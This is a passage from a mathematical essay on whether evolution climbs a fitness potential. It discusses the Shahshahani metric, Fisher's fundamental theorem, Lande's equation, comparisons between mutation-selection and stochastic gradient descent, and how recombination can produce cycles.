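since the $z_i$ add up to zero. This is exactly the change in mean fitness, so the total along any walk is the difference in mean fitness between its ends, and the total round any closed loop is zero. Mean fitness is a potential function for selection with fixed fitnesses, provided that we use the Shahshahani metric.

Yuzbashyan, Feigel and Morozov (2026), in *Fluctuation theorems and exact multi-allele fixation probabilities*, write selection in a form that shows how to repair the derivative test. In the example it is

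$$\begin{pmatrix}dx/dt\\ dy/dt\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}x(1-x)&-xy\\-xy&y(1-y)\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}-3\\-2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The column on the right contains the slopes of mean fitness, $4-3x-2y$, which are −3 and −2. The matrix converts these slopes into velocities. At the example's state, the matrix has 0.25 and 0.21 on the diagonal and −0.15 elsewhere, so the velocities are −0.45 and 0.03, as before. We apply the derivative test to the column alone, without the matrix. Its entries are constants, so both cross-derivatives are zero and the column passes the test. For the beetles, the new metric replaces the cubic potential found earlier with a simpler one, their mean growth rate of $0.69+0.41p$.

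Some processes aren't gradients under any metric. When a state follows a gradient, its potential increases whenever it moves, whatever the metric, so it can't go round in circles the way a state in the field $(-y,x)$ does. The Shahshahani metric also isn't fitted to a particular set of fitnesses, since it depends only on the frequencies.

The Shahshahani metric also has a justification in statistics. Harper's *Information Geometry and Evolutionary Game Theory* (2009) shows that it is the same as the Fisher information metric, which measures how easily samples can distinguish two nearby probability distributions. It is the only metric, up to a constant factor, that respects sufficient statistics, the summaries of data that lose no information about the distribution. If we plot the square roots of the frequencies, the squares of the coordinates add up to one, so the triangle of states for three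 types becomes an eighth of a sphere. Shahshahani length is twice the ordinary length measured along its surface.

### One locus in a diploid species

In a diploid species, an allele has no fixed fitness because its success depends on the allele it is paired with. Let $a_{ij}$ be the fitness of an organism with alleles $i$ and $j$. If mating is random and genotypes stay in the proportions it produces, a copy of allele $i$ is paired with allele $j$ with probability $p_j$. The average fitness of allele $i$ is then $f_i=\sum_j a_{ij}p_j$, which changes with the allele frequencies $p_j$.

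A potential exists all the same. If it doesn't matter which allele came from which parent, then $a_{ij}=a_{ji}$. Let

$$V=\frac12\sum_{i,j}a_{ij}\,p_i\,p_j .$$

This is half of mean fitness. Each pair of different alleles appears twice in the sum, as $ij$ and as $ji$, so differentiating by $p_i$ gives $\sum_j a_{ij}p_j$, which is $f_i$. Harper gives the general theorem that if the fitnesses are the partial derivatives of some function $V$, the replicator equation follows the gradient of $V$ in the Shahshahani metric, and $V$ rises at a rate equal to the variance of those fitnesses.

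The earlier landscape with two peaks, where genotypes with two, one and no copies of $A_1$ had fitnesses of 1.1, 0.8 and 1, is an example. At $p=0.3$, allele $A_1$ has an average fitness of 0.89 and the other allele 0.94, so mean fitness is 0.925. The frequency of $A_1$ changes at the rate $0.3\times(0.89-0.925)=-0.0105$. Wright's formula, $\tfrac12p(1-p)$ times the slope of mean fitness, gives the same rate, since the slope here is −0.1. The variance in average fitness between alleles is 0.000525, and mean fitness rises at a rate of twice this variance, 0.00105.

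Twice the variance between alleles is called the additive genetic variance. The factor of two is there because each organism here has two copies of the gene. The additive variance is the part of the variance in fitness that we could predict by giving each allele a fixed value and adding up the values an organism carries. In this example, it makes up only 9% of the variance in fitness among all the genotypes, which is about 0.0121. The rest comes from dominance, meaning that the fitness of organisms with one copy of each allele is not halfway between the fitnesses of the other two kinds. At the bottom of the valley, $p=0.4$, the additive part is zero and selection does not change the allele frequencies, although the genotypes still differ in fitness.

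*Mathematical Model of Evolution of Non-Degenerate Replicator Systems* (2026) points out that when fitnesses have this linear form, mean fitness obeys the variance rule only if the table of fitnesses is symmetric ($a_{ij}=a_{ji}$). Heredity makes the table symmetric at one diploid locus, but the table for contests between different types is usually not symmetric.

In 1958 the population geneticist Motoo Kimura described the same geometry differently. His maximum principle states that, of all changes whose squared Shahshahani length equals the variance in fitness, selection produces the one that raises mean fitness fastest. For the three types with fixed fitnesses, selection raises mean fitness at a rate of 1.29, while the ordinary steepest route, slowed to the same Shahshahani length, would raise it at 1.26.

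A fastest change exists only if the length of a step is limited, since doubling any uphill step doubles the gain. *Natural Gradient in Evolutionary Games* (Jaćimović, 2022) measures that length by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new distributions. Among steps with the same small divergence, the steepest follows the Shahshahani gradient. The paper extends this result to populations whose traits follow a normal distribution, using the Fisher information metric for normal distributions instead.

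### Average traits and Lande's equation

Biologists can seldom list every genotype that affects body size or the length of a beak. They track average trait values instead, using an equation named after Russell Lande:

$$\Delta\bar z=G\,\beta .$$

Here $\Delta\bar z$ is the change in the list of average traits over one generation. The selection gradient $\beta$ lists how steeply relative fitness rises with each trait when the others stay the same. $G$ is the genetic covariance matrix, with the heritable variance of each trait on its diagonal and the covariances between traits elsewhere. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, derives the equation in a form that uses the covariances of the trait values themselves, and describes the matrix as a metric that changes both the length and the direction of the step. (Some machine-learning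 optimisers rescale their steps in a similar way.)

Suppose that selection favours longer wings and, half as strongly, shorter legs, so that $\beta=(1,-0.5)$. Suppose also that both traits have a genetic variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.8, because many genes that lengthen wings also lengthen legs. Then

$$\Delta\bar z=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.8\\0.8&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\-0.5\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.6\\0.3\end{pmatrix}.$$

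Legs get longer although selection favours shorter ones, because the correlated response to selection on wings outweighs the direct selection on legs. The population moves at an angle of 53° to the steepest direction, but it still goes uphill, with an expected gain in relative fitness of $\beta\cdot G\beta=0.6-0.15=0.45$. This product can never be negative, because $G$ is a covariance matrix, but it can be zero. If the covariance were 1 and selection favoured longer wings and shorter legs equally strongly, the population would have no heritable variation in the favoured direction and would stay where it was, even though it had not reached a peak.

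The replicator equation has the same structure. In the example with three types, $x(1-x)$ is the variance of a variable that equals 1 for individuals of type 1 and 0 for the others, and $-xy$ is the covariance between this variable and the corresponding variable for type 2. The matrix that Yuzbashyan and colleagues use is therefore a covariance matrix.

That matrix depends only on the frequencies, but $G$ can differ between populations with the same average traits. If two populations have the same average wing and leg lengths but different covariances, they will take different routes up the same hill, possibly to different peaks. To treat Lande's equation as gradient ascent over many generations, we have to assume that $G$ stays roughly constant, or at least know how it changes.

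### What Fisher's fundamental theorem claims

The rule that mean fitness rises at a rate equal to a variance looks like Fisher's 1930 fundamental theorem of natural selection. Fisher wrote that the rate of increase in an organism's fitness is "equal to its genetic variance in fitness at that time", by which he meant the additive genetic variance. He thought the theorem was exact and general, and compared it with the second law of thermodynamics.

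For about forty years almost everyone read Fisher's theorem as describing the total change in mean fitness. Read that way, it is true of the models above but false in general. Frank and Slatkin (1992), in *Fisher's Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, list some of the conditions it needs. Genes at different loci must not interact in their effects on fitness, alleles at different loci must not be statistically associated, and fitness must not depend on genotype frequencies. In 1964 Patrick Moran showed that mean fitness can fall when selection acts on two linked loci that interact.

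George Price proposed another reading. Price (1972), in *Fisher's 'fundamental theorem' made clear*, argued that Fisher was describing only part of the change. Let $q_k$ be the frequency of allele $k$ and $b_k$ its average effect on fitness. To find the average effect, Frank explains, imagine replacing copies of the allele one at a time with its alternative, each in the body that actually carries it, and average the resulting changes in fitness. Mean fitness is then $M=\sum_k b_kq_k$, with constant terms absorbed into the $b_k$, and a small change in it has two parts:

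$$dM=\sum_k b_k\,dq_k+\sum_k q_k\,db_k .$$

The sum on the left is the change due to new gene frequencies, with every average effect held fixed. Fisher attributed this part to natural selection, and it always equals the additive genetic variance. Everything that alters the average effects belongs to the other sum, which Fisher called a change in the environment. He used "environment" unusually broadly, to include not only the weather, crowding and rival species but also dominance, interactions between genes, and the effects of the changing gene frequencies themselves.

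Price based his case partly on a close reading of Fisher, who in several places wrote of the increase "ascribable to natural selection" or used a similar phrase, but usually left out this qualification and expected readers to supply it. Price agreed with the theorem but not with its presentation, calling one definition "the most confusing published scientific writing I know of". Warren Ewens gave a full proof along the same lines in 1989.

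The two readings of the theorem can disagree when population size is constant. Suppose the three types again have growth rates of 1, 2 and 4, but crowding lowers every individual's growth rate by whatever amount keeps the total number steady. That amount is initially 1.9, so the actual growth rates are −0.9, 0.1 and 2.1. Crowding affects all types equally, so the frequencies change exactly as before. Mean fitness, now the mean of the actual growth rates, stays at zero, because selection initially raises it at a rate of 1.29 and growing competition lowers it at the same rate. The theorem therefore fails on the older reading but holds exactly on Price and Ewens's. The average of the uncrowded growth rates is still a potential, so mean fitness can fail to rise even when a potential exists.

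Frank and Slatkin discuss a similar case in birds. Larger clutches seem to bring higher fitness, and clutch size is heritable, yet average clutch size in wild populations apparently stays the same. In a model by Cooke and colleagues, aggressive birds win larger territories and lay more eggs, so selection favours aggression. But the amount of land is fixed, so as every bird's neighbours become more aggressive, neither the average territory nor the average clutch grows.

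Fisher expected this kind of balance to be normal. A species whose mean growth rate stayed above zero would overrun the world, and one whose rate stayed below zero would disappear. Fisher's own equation for total mean fitness, as Price presents it, is

$$\frac{dM}{dt}=W-D-\frac{M}{C},$$

where $W$ is the additive genetic variance, $D$ the rate at which the environment deteriorates, and $M/C$ the effect of population pressure. If $W$, $D$ and $C$ are constant, $M$ approaches the level $C(W-D)$, and a population that starts above this level has falling mean fitness. Someone who wrote this equation can hardly have believed that mean fitness always rises. Grafen (2020), in *A simple completion of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection*, extends the model to let the variance and the rate of deterioration change, and adds terms for new mutations and for stabilising selection, which favours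 intermediate trait values.

Fisher rejected mean fitness as a general potential because selection acts on individuals. He objected in 1941 that Wright's equation describes selection "as though it were governed by the average condition of the species". As Frank and Slatkin note, he didn't dispute Wright's algebra. An allele spreads if its carriers outreproduce the others, whatever this does to mean fitness. The slopes of mean fitness match the advantages of the alleles in special cases, such as one diploid locus with fixed genotype fitnesses.

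Opinions differ on how important the theorem is under the newer reading. Price thought it correct but less important than Fisher believed, because the standard of fitness shifts from one instant to the next. He wrote that mean fitness, measured by any fixed standard, is "about as likely to decrease under natural selection as to increase". Ewens was also disappointed. Frank and Slatkin defend the theorem because it separates selection from its ecological consequences. *Causal attribution by the chain rule* (Frank, 2026) compares this separation with isolating the force of gravity from the actual path of a falling body. Frank accepts that many biologists still reject Fisher's decision to count only changes in gene frequency as the direct effect of selection.

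The newer reading holds too generally to settle whether evolution climbs. Baez proves a version of it for types that copy themselves: the part of the change in mean fitness that comes from changing frequencies equals the variance in fitness, however fitness depends on the population. This covers rock-paper-scissors competition in which the frequencies cycle. In the standard version of that model, mean fitness stays constant because the part of its change due to selection is always positive and the part due to the "environment" cancels it. Selection's contribution therefore adds up to a positive amount over each cycle, even though the population returns to where it started.

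## How closely mutation and selection match stochastic gradient descent

Selection with fixed fitnesses raises mean fitness, but it only changes the proportions of the types that a population already has. Training an AI model gives its parameters new values, so a comparison between evolution and training must include mutation. The basic training method is stochastic gradient descent (SGD). At each step, SGD draws a small random sample of the training data (a mini-batch), computes the gradient of the loss on that sample, and moves the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces it. Because the samples are random, each step is a noisy version of the step that all the data would give.

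In a blog post, Oliver Sourbut proved that a simple model of mutation and selection does something similar. The model's state is a single genome, written as a list of numbers $x$, rather than a list of frequencies. A fixed function $f$ gives each genome's fitness, which loosely means how well its carrier competes.

### One parent and one mutant

Each round starts with one parent, which splits into an exact copy of itself and a mutant with genome $x+\varepsilon$. The mutation $\varepsilon$ is random, with every direction equally likely. One of the two offspring becomes the next parent. The mutant wins with probability $S(\Delta f)$, where $\Delta f=f(x+\varepsilon)-f(x)$ is its advantage and $S$ never falls as the advantage grows. If the copy wins, the genome is the same as before and there is another round. A step is complete when a mutant wins, so the probability density of the step $\varepsilon$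 is proportional to

$$P(\varepsilon)\,S\big(f(x+\varepsilon)-f(x)\big),$$

where $P$ is the density of mutations.

For very small mutations, only the local slope of $f$ matters, so the mutant's advantage is approximately $|\varepsilon|\,|\nabla f|\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the mutation and the gradient. Its chance of winning therefore depends only on the mutation's length and this angle. Each mutation has an equally likely mirror image on the other side of the gradient that wins equally often, so the sideways parts cancel in the average. Each uphill mutation also has an equally likely downhill opposite, but the uphill one wins at least as often. The average step therefore points along the gradient, unless $S$ is flat, in which case it is zero.

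Suppose the slope is 3 and each mutation has length 0.1 and goes uphill, downhill, left or right with equal probability. Suppose also that the mutant wins with probability $1/(1+e^{-\Delta f})$, a common choice called the logistic rule. An uphill mutant has an advantage of $\Delta f=0.3$ and wins 57.4% of the time, a downhill one wins 42.6% of the time, and a sideways one wins half the time. Of the mutants that win, 28.7% have gone uphill, 21.3% downhill and 50% sideways. The average winning step is therefore $0.1\times(0.287-0.213)\approx0.0074$ uphill, which is small compared with the length of each step.

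Smaller mutations don't make the path smoother. This follows from a similar result that Whitelam and colleagues published in 2021. Their procedure randomly mutates the weights of one neural network. It always accepts a mutation that lowers the loss, and accepts one that raises the loss by $\Delta U$ with probability $e^{-\beta\Delta U}$. For small mutations with variance $\sigma^2$ in each weight, this amounts to gradient descent with a learning rate of $\beta\sigma^2/2$, plus random noise with variance $\sigma^2$. Halving $\sigma^2$ halves both, so the same expected progress takes twice as many steps and the total noise variance is unchanged. In SGD, halving the learning rate quarters the noise variance in each step, so the total over the same distance is halved. To get a smoother path in the mutation model, you have to raise $\beta$, which makes selection stricter.

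### What the proof takes for granted

Sourbut lists six assumptions and says that none is wholly true of real natural selection. Five of them concern the genome, the mutations and the population:

| Assumption | What happens without it |
|---|---|
| A genome is a fixed-length list of continuous numbers | DNA changes in whole letters, so neighbouring genomes differ in fitness but there is no exact gradient |
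| Mutations are equally likely in every direction | The average step tilts towards directions in which mutations are larger or more common |
| Mutations are vanishingly small | The curvature of $f$ also affects which mutants win, and a large mutation can cross a valley |
| There is one parent, with two offspring | The proof still works if each mutation spreads to everyone or disappears before the next one arises |
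| Organisms do not exchange genes | The proof needs a different model, with further assumptions |

Even if mutations are more common along some axes than others, the average step still goes uphill as long as each mutation is as likely as its exact opposite. It doesn't take the steepest route, much as in Lande's equation. The average step can point downhill when mutations in one direction outnumber those in the opposite direction.

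Large populations usually contain several spreading mutations at once. Without gene exchange, the carriers of different mutations compete with each other, and the proof does not apply. Gene exchange can bring the mutations together in the same genome, and Sourbut sketches an argument for this case. It assumes that the whole population eventually mixes and that each mutation is too small to alter the advantage of the others. Each mutation then spreads or dies out independently, and the successful ones add up to a step that follows the gradient on average. The mixing assumption excludes cases where one species splits into two.

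The remaining assumption is that $f$ is fixed. In nature, a genome's fitness depends on the climate, other species and the rest of its own population. The proof can still apply to a single step, but the next step may follow the gradient of a different function. Sourbut concludes that natural selection may be equivalent to SGD locally, but that over longer periods it looks more like self-play, in which an AI system trains against versions of itself.

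### The dispute over equivalence

Sourbut called the two processes mathematically equivalent under these assumptions. A pseudonymous commenter, nostalgebraist, objected that "equivalent" should mean everything matches, including the noise.

The noise in SGD comes from the choice of data, so it reflects patterns in the data. Suppose the full data give no reason to change either of two parameters, but each individual example pushes both up or both down. SGD will move them together at every step. In Sourbut's model they move independently, because mutations have no preferred direction and neither parameter affects selection. Sourbut replied that a model with a varying environment could produce correlated noise for much the same reason, but conceded that the proof had not shown that the noise in the model matches the noise in SGD.

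The size of the steps is another difference. SGD multiplies the gradient by a learning rate that doesn't depend on how steep the slope is, whereas Sourbut's proof says only that steeper slopes never give shorter average steps. nostalgebraist wanted to know when the learning rate would be constant. If $S$ is smooth and rising at zero, the average step for small mutations is

$$\frac{S'(0)}{S(0)}\,\sigma^2\,\nabla f,$$

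so the rate is constant, and for the logistic rule it is $\sigma^2/2$. But if the fitter competitor always wins and a coin toss settles ties, the average step in the example with four directions is 0.05 whether the slope is 3 or 0.03. So the objection is correct for some selection rules and not for others.

nostalgebraist also thought the result was close to inevitable. Mutations in the model treat all directions alike and are too small to detect curvature, so the gradient is the only thing that could give the average step a direction. By this standard, nearly any method that doesn't use second derivatives would count as gradient descent. That includes Adam, a popular training algorithm that is much faster than SGD and finds solutions with different characteristics. Sourbut doubted that such differences mattered for the conclusions people draw from the analogy, and nostalgebraist answered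 that this depends on the conclusions. Sourbut later described the model as taking noisy gradient steps, and accepted that calling it "SGD" without qualification might mislead.

A match in the average direction seems too little to call an equivalence. But the details of the noise matter less than the fixed function $f$ to whether evolution has a potential. The proof assumes such a function and shows that mutation and selection climb it on average, but gives no reason to think that real populations have one.

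### From single genomes to populations

In *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD* (2023), Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic use Gillespie and Orr's model of adaptation from population genetics. It describes haploid populations in which selection is strong and mutations are rare, so each mutation can take over before another interferes. Their algorithm creates $N$ random mutants of a neural network, tests each separately and keeps the best. They prove that as $N$ grows and the steps shrink, the best mutant approaches the result of an SGD step on the same mini-batch. Because the mutants are tested on the same data SGD uses, this limit also reproduces the noise from the choice of data, which Sourbut's model does not.

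The limit is far from practical conditions, however. In three dimensions, about one random direction in 15 lies within 30 degrees of the gradient. In 100 dimensions, the proportion is roughly one in $10^{31}$, according to a formula from Kucharavy and colleagues. Yet when they trained a network of 9,854 parameters to recognise handwritten digits, using only 20 mutants per step, it reached over 60% accuracy after 800 steps. They attribute this to large networks having many different directions of improvement. SGD's own steps also vary in direction. With mini-batches of four images, the most common angle between two possible steps was about 80 degrees. The experiment shows that mutation and selection can train a network without closely following the gradient, so it is weak evidence that the two methods take similar paths.

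Frank's force-metric-bias law applies to any population at all. The law is

$$\Delta\bar z=M\beta+b+\xi .$$

The first term is Lande's equation, with the selection gradient $\beta$ as the "force" and the covariance matrix $M$ as the "metric". The "bias" $b$ covers changes in traits between parent and offspring, and $\xi$ is noise. SGD, Newton's method and Adam fit the same formula with other choices for the terms. When trait variation is very small, the slopes in $\beta$ become the gradient of fitness at a point.

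The law is so general because its main terms come from rearranging the definition of a change in an average. Relative fitness here means a type's new frequency divided by its old one, whatever caused the change. Suppose half of a population has trait value 0 and half has 1, and a storm happens to kill more of the first group, leaving frequencies of 0.4 and 0.6. The relative fitnesses are then 0.8 and 1.2, the slope of fitness against the trait is 0.4, and the variance of the trait is 0.25. The slope times the variance is 0.1, which is exactly the change in the average trait, even though the trait had no effect on who survived. Frank calls the law a "notational partition of change" and adds the noise term separately, without deriving it from random births and deaths. The law is useful for comparing algorithms, but because it fits every possible change, it cannot show that evolution climbs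 the gradient of any function.

Grimmer (2026), in *Direct From Darwin*, makes more specific assumptions and gets a more specific result. The population is asexual and effectively infinite, and its genomes are lists of continuous numbers. An individual's fitness $f(x)$, now meaning its expected number of surviving offspring, does not depend on who else is in the population. Grimmer follows a lineage, a group of similar individuals and their descendants, whose genomes have a narrow normal distribution with mean $\bar x$ and variance $V$. If mutation adds a variance of $\mu^2$ per generation, then to a good approximation

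$$\bar x_{\text{new}}=\bar x+V\,\nabla\log f(\bar x),\qquad V_{\text{new}}=V+\mu^2 .$$

The variance acts as the learning rate. The descendants of a single individual have no variance at first, so selection cannot move their average. The variance is $\mu^2$ after one generation and $2\mu^2$ after two, so their average moves faster each generation until they are too spread out for the approximation to hold.

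To keep the lineage narrow, Grimmer follows a randomly chosen part of it in each generation. The average of this part differs from the average of the whole by a random amount, which adds noise to the gradient step. The noise must have variance

$$W=\mu^2-(V_{\text{new}}-V),$$

where $V_{\text{new}}$ is now the variance of the chosen part. A constant learning rate therefore comes with noise of variance $\mu^2$, as in Whitelam's result, and lowering the learning rate adds more. Grimmer shows that many training algorithms, including SGD, describe lineages in such a population if they have the right amount of noise. Adam needs a modification, because its momentum carries it across flat ground, where selection has no effect.

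Unlike ordinary random drift, this noise comes only from the choice of which part of the population to follow. The population as a whole evolves deterministically. If we instead followed one individual, then one of its offspring, and so on, the variance would always be zero, and the lineage would wander at random with no tendency to go uphill. Selection would show up only in the number of descendants each lineage leaves. Both descriptions are correct for the same population, so whether a lineage follows the gradient depends partly on how we group individuals.

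Even a lineage with some variance may move mostly at random. Grimmer tried the method on a standard test landscape, a narrow curving ridge. The approximation required a variance of about $3\times10^{-6}$, but mutation added noise with a variance of $10^{-4}$, so the lineage followed a largely random path. A lineage stretched along the ridge did much better.

Even for selection alone, natural gradient descent is a closer match than plain SGD. In *Conjugate Natural Selection*, Raab, de Alfaro and Liu (2022) consider populations too varied to list every type, so they summarise each one by a few parameters, such as a mean and a variance. They prove that natural gradient descent, which measures steps by the Fisher information metric, is then the best approximation to the replicator equation, in that it gives the smallest average squared error in the types' relative growth rates. For a normal distribution,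 natural gradient descent multiplies the slope with respect to the mean by the variance, the same factor as in Grimmer's rule, which ordinary gradient descent leaves out.

### Successive gradients need not belong to one function

SGD itself uses a different function at each step, because each mini-batch has its own loss. Suppose a model with one parameter $x$ is trained on two examples, with losses $(x-1)^2$ and $(x-3)^2$. SGD moves towards 1 when it draws the first example and towards 3 when it draws the second. But at every $x$, the average of the two gradients is the gradient of $(x-2)^2+1$. This function stays fixed throughout training, and SGD descends it on average.

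A changing environment can work in the same way. Grimmer allows each generation to have its own fitness function, drawn at random, as if some generations of birds grew up in a desert and others in a swamp. As long as the probability of each environment stays the same, a lineage climbs a single function, the average of log fitness over all the environments, although no generation experiences that average. The function changes if the probabilities change.

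Things are different when the fitness function depends on the present state. Take Sourbut's model with a genome of two numbers, and suppose that a mutant $y$ has the following advantage over its parent $x$:

$$x_1y_2-x_2y_1 .$$

A mutant identical to its parent has an advantage of zero. The average step goes up when the parent is at $(1,0)$, where the advantage is $y_2$, and left when the parent is at $(0,1)$, where the advantage is $-y_1$. In general, the gradient at the parent's position is $(-x_2,\,x_1)$, the circling field that has no potential. Mutations can still be tiny and equally likely in all directions, and the average step still points along the current fitness gradient. But with the logistic rule, the average path is a circle, so it returns to the original genome even though selection favours mutants fitter than their parent at every point.

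Any rule of motion follows some gradient at each moment. If the rule gives the arrow $(a,b)$ at some state, that arrow is the gradient of the function $ay_1+by_2$. So saying that evolution always moves along some gradient doesn't rule anything out. A potential is a single function whose gradient gives the arrow at every state. Sourbut, Whitelam, Kucharavy and Grimmer all obtain their results for cases in which that function is given in advance.

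Sourbut makes a similar point about real lineages. Natural selection favours types that can outcompete their contemporaries, so nothing guarantees that they would also beat their extinct ancestors. Sourbut suggests that a chicken might not do well against a velociraptor.

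## How recombination and mutation can remove the potential

In the circling example above, the fitness function changed with the parent's genome. A potential can also disappear when every genotype has a fixed fitness, because recombination and mutation can each lower a population's mean fitness.

### Breaking up good combinations

Take two loci with two alleles each. There are four possible combinations, $A_1B_1$, $A_1B_2$, $A_2B_1$ and $A_2B_2$, with frequencies $p_1$ to $p_4$. The association between the alleles at the two loci is called linkage disequilibrium:

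$$D=p_1p_4-p_2p_3 .$$

It is zero when each combination is as common as the frequencies of its two alleles would lead you to expect, and positive when $A_1$ turns up with $B_1$ more often than that. (The name is misleading, since loci on different chromosomes can be in linkage disequilibrium too.)

Recombination removes the association. Let $r$ be the probability that a parent passes on an A allele from one of its own parents and a B allele from the other. $r$ is 1/2 for loci on different chromosomes and close to zero for loci very close together on the same chromosome. Without selection, each generation of random mating multiplies $D$ by $1-r$. In the earlier example, which started with equal numbers of $A_1B_1$ and $A_2B_2$, $D$ fell from 1/4 to 1/8 in one generation.

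Now suppose that the two genes code for parts of one molecule in a haploid organism that mates, such as yeast, and that the parts work best when they match. Let $A_1B_1$ and $A_2B_2$ have a fitness of 1.1 and the mismatched combinations a fitness of 1. This is an example of epistasis, in which the effect of an allele on fitness depends on the alleles at other loci. A population with equal numbers of $A_1B_1$ and $A_2B_2$ has a mean fitness of 1.1. Both types are equally fit, so selection changes nothing, but recombination with $r=1/2$ makes a quarter of the offspring mismatched, and mean fitness drops to 1.075. In the next generation, selection raises the matched share from 75% to 76.7%, recombination cuts it to 63.4%, and mean fitness falls to 1.063. Mean fitness keeps falling towards 1.052, where selection raises the matched share from 52.4% to 54.7% in every generation and recombination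 returns it to 52.4%.

*The Effect of Epistasis in the Standard Two-Locus Model* (Deakin, 1973) lists three negative results from Moran's 1964 work. Mean fitness is not a function of the allele frequencies alone, the population's rest points need not be stationary points of mean fitness, and mean fitness can decrease from one generation to the next. Moran worked with diploids, but the yeast example has all three features. Mean fitness falls from 1.1 to 1.052 while every allele stays at a frequency of 1/2, so the same allele frequencies correspond to many values of mean fitness. The population also comes to rest even though more matched combinations would still raise mean fitness.

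This rest point is also unstable. If the frequencies of $A_1$ and $B_1$ start slightly above one half, mean fitness falls at first, but $A_1B_1$ eventually takes over and mean fitness climbs back to 1.1.

### Cycles with fixed fitnesses

Moran's results rule out mean fitness as a Lyapunov function, but some other function might still rise along every path. Hastings (1987), in *Monotonic Change of the Mean Phenotype in Two-Locus Models*, gives an example in which stabilising selection acts on a trait controlled by two loci. Mean fitness does not change monotonically in this model, but the trait's mean always moves closer to the optimum. The distance from the trait's mean to the optimum can therefore order the states in place of mean fitness, and Hastings used it to prove where the population ends up.

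A cycle rules out every candidate potential function. Hastings (1981), in *Stable cycling in discrete-time genetic models*, found such cycles in models with two loci, two alleles at each, separate generations and constant fitnesses. Hastings searched numerically for a Hopf bifurcation, in which a rest point that the state used to spiral into becomes one that it spirals out of as a parameter (here a fitness or the recombination rate) passes a critical value. If the bifurcation is of the stable kind, a closed loop appears around the rest point and nearby paths settle onto it. Hastings pointed out that field biologists could therefore mistake the rising part of a cycle for the spread of an allele under directional selection.

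The mathematician Ethan Akin found stable cycles in the continuous-time version at about the same time. This was unexpected because, according to Hofbauer's *Gradients versus Cycling in Genetic Selection Models* (1984), population geneticists generally believed that their equations did not produce such cycles, except perhaps when fitness depends on frequency.

Neither selection nor recombination produces cycles by itself. Without recombination ($r=0$), the four allele combinations behave like four alleles at one locus, and mean fitness is a potential in the Shahshahani metric, which divides each squared change in frequency by the frequency. Recombination alone steadily reduces the association $D$ between the loci to zero, so $-D^2$ is a Lyapunov function. But selection can increase the association, and recombination can lower mean fitness, so neither function has to rise when both processes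 act.

Hofbauer (1985), in *The Selection Mutation Equation*, gives a version of the derivative test that shows where the trouble starts. Write any process in the replicator form, $dp_i/dt=p_i(f_i-\bar f)$, where $f_i$ now includes everything that changes type $i$'s share. The process is a gradient in the Shahshahani metric exactly when, for every three types $i$, $j$ and $k$,

$$\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial p_j}+\frac{\partial f_j}{\partial p_k}+\frac{\partial f_k}{\partial p_i}=\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial p_k}+\frac{\partial f_k}{\partial p_j}+\frac{\partial f_j}{\partial p_i}.$$

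Each term is the effect of one type's frequency on another type's growth rate. The left side adds these effects in one direction around the ring of three types, and the right side adds them in the other direction. Selection on diploid genotypes passes the test because the table of fitnesses is symmetric, so type $j$ affects type $i$ exactly as $i$ affects $j$. Recombination contributes $-rD/p_1$ to the growth rate of $A_1B_1$ and $+rD/p_2$ to that of $A_1B_2$, with similar terms for the other two types. If the four frequencies are 0.4, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the first three types give $1.0\,r$ on the left and $2.25\,r$ on the right, so recombination fails the test.

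Akin proved that any process that is not a gradient in the Shahshahani metric can produce cycles when combined with selection, provided that the genotypes have suitable fitnesses. Roughly, motion near a rest point has one part that moves the state towards or away from the point and another that turns it around the point. In this metric, selection with fixed genotype fitnesses contributes no turning, but recombination does. If we choose the fitnesses so that selection's outward push cancels recombination's inward pull, only the turning remains and the population can cycle.

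The theorem does not establish that the cycles are stable or common. Hofbauer's 1984 survey describes a special case in which $A_1B_2$ and $A_2B_1$ have identical fitnesses. The equations then match those for a single locus whose genotypes differ in both fertility and death rate. M. Koth, a doctoral student, had just found both stable and unstable cycles in that single-locus model. These cycles seemed limited in size, and generally disappeared soon after they formed as the parameter continued to change.

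### Weak selection brings back a landscape

Kimura replied to Moran in 1965 that if selection is weak compared with recombination, the population soon reaches quasi-linkage equilibrium, in which $D$ is small and changes very slowly. Mean fitness then rises at a rate approximately equal to the additive genetic variance, much as it does with one locus.

Reducing the advantage of matched combinations in the yeast example from 10% to 1% lowers the value at which $D$ settles by about the same factor, from 0.012 to 0.0012. Recombination takes $D$ from 1/4 to below 0.003 within eight generations, whereas the allele frequencies need hundreds of generations to change much. So mean fitness falls during a short opening phase, which is followed by a much longer phase in which the allele frequencies almost completely determine the state.

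Let $u$ be the frequency of $A_1$ and $v$ the frequency of $B_1$. In a diploid population with $D$ close to zero, they follow

$$\frac{du}{dt}=\tfrac12u(1-u)\frac{\partial\bar f}{\partial u},\qquad \frac{dv}{dt}=\tfrac12v(1-v)\frac{\partial\bar f}{\partial v},$$

which is Wright's formula, applied once to each locus. Both slopes belong to a single function, $\bar f(u,v)$, so Wright's landscape exists after all, as an approximation. The remaining association is small but not zero, and its effect on mean fitness can be negative. When the allele frequencies are hardly moving, the additive variance is tiny too, and mean fitness can still dip slightly.

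Small errors like these could matter over a long time, so an approximate landscape does not by itself exclude cycles. *Convergence of multilocus systems under weak epistasis or weak selection* (Nagylaki, Hofbauer and Brunovský, 1999) proves that if selection is weak enough, the population always converges to a rest point, so it cannot cycle. The same is true if selection is strong but epistasis is weak enough. Both results allow any number of loci and alleles, any arrangement of the loci on the chromosomes and any pattern of dominance, but they assume fixed fitnesses, random mating and separate generations. The proof for weak epistasis starts from an older result by Ewens, that mean fitness still rises when the effects of different loci on fitness add up.

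In the weak-selection case, the theorem's non-degeneracy condition requires every rest point of the approximate equations to be hyperbolic, meaning that a small displacement from it grows or shrinks exponentially in every direction. The small terms that the approximation leaves out can shift such a rest point slightly, but cannot change whether displacements from it grow or shrink. If displacements in some direction do neither, even a tiny extra term may determine where the population goes. Nagylaki and colleagues prove that the condition is generic, so only exceptional fitnesses violate it. Two alleles with identical effects violate it, but you can count them as one allele.

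*A Survey on Migration-Selection Models in Population Genetics* (2013) describes an extension to several populations that exchange migrants, with a proof that follows the same two stages. In the first stage, the populations quickly become genetically similar and approach quasi-linkage equilibrium. This stage is short in evolutionary terms unless migration is very weak or the loci are very close together. In the second stage, the dynamics are a slight perturbation of a gradient-like process.

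### How weak is weak enough?

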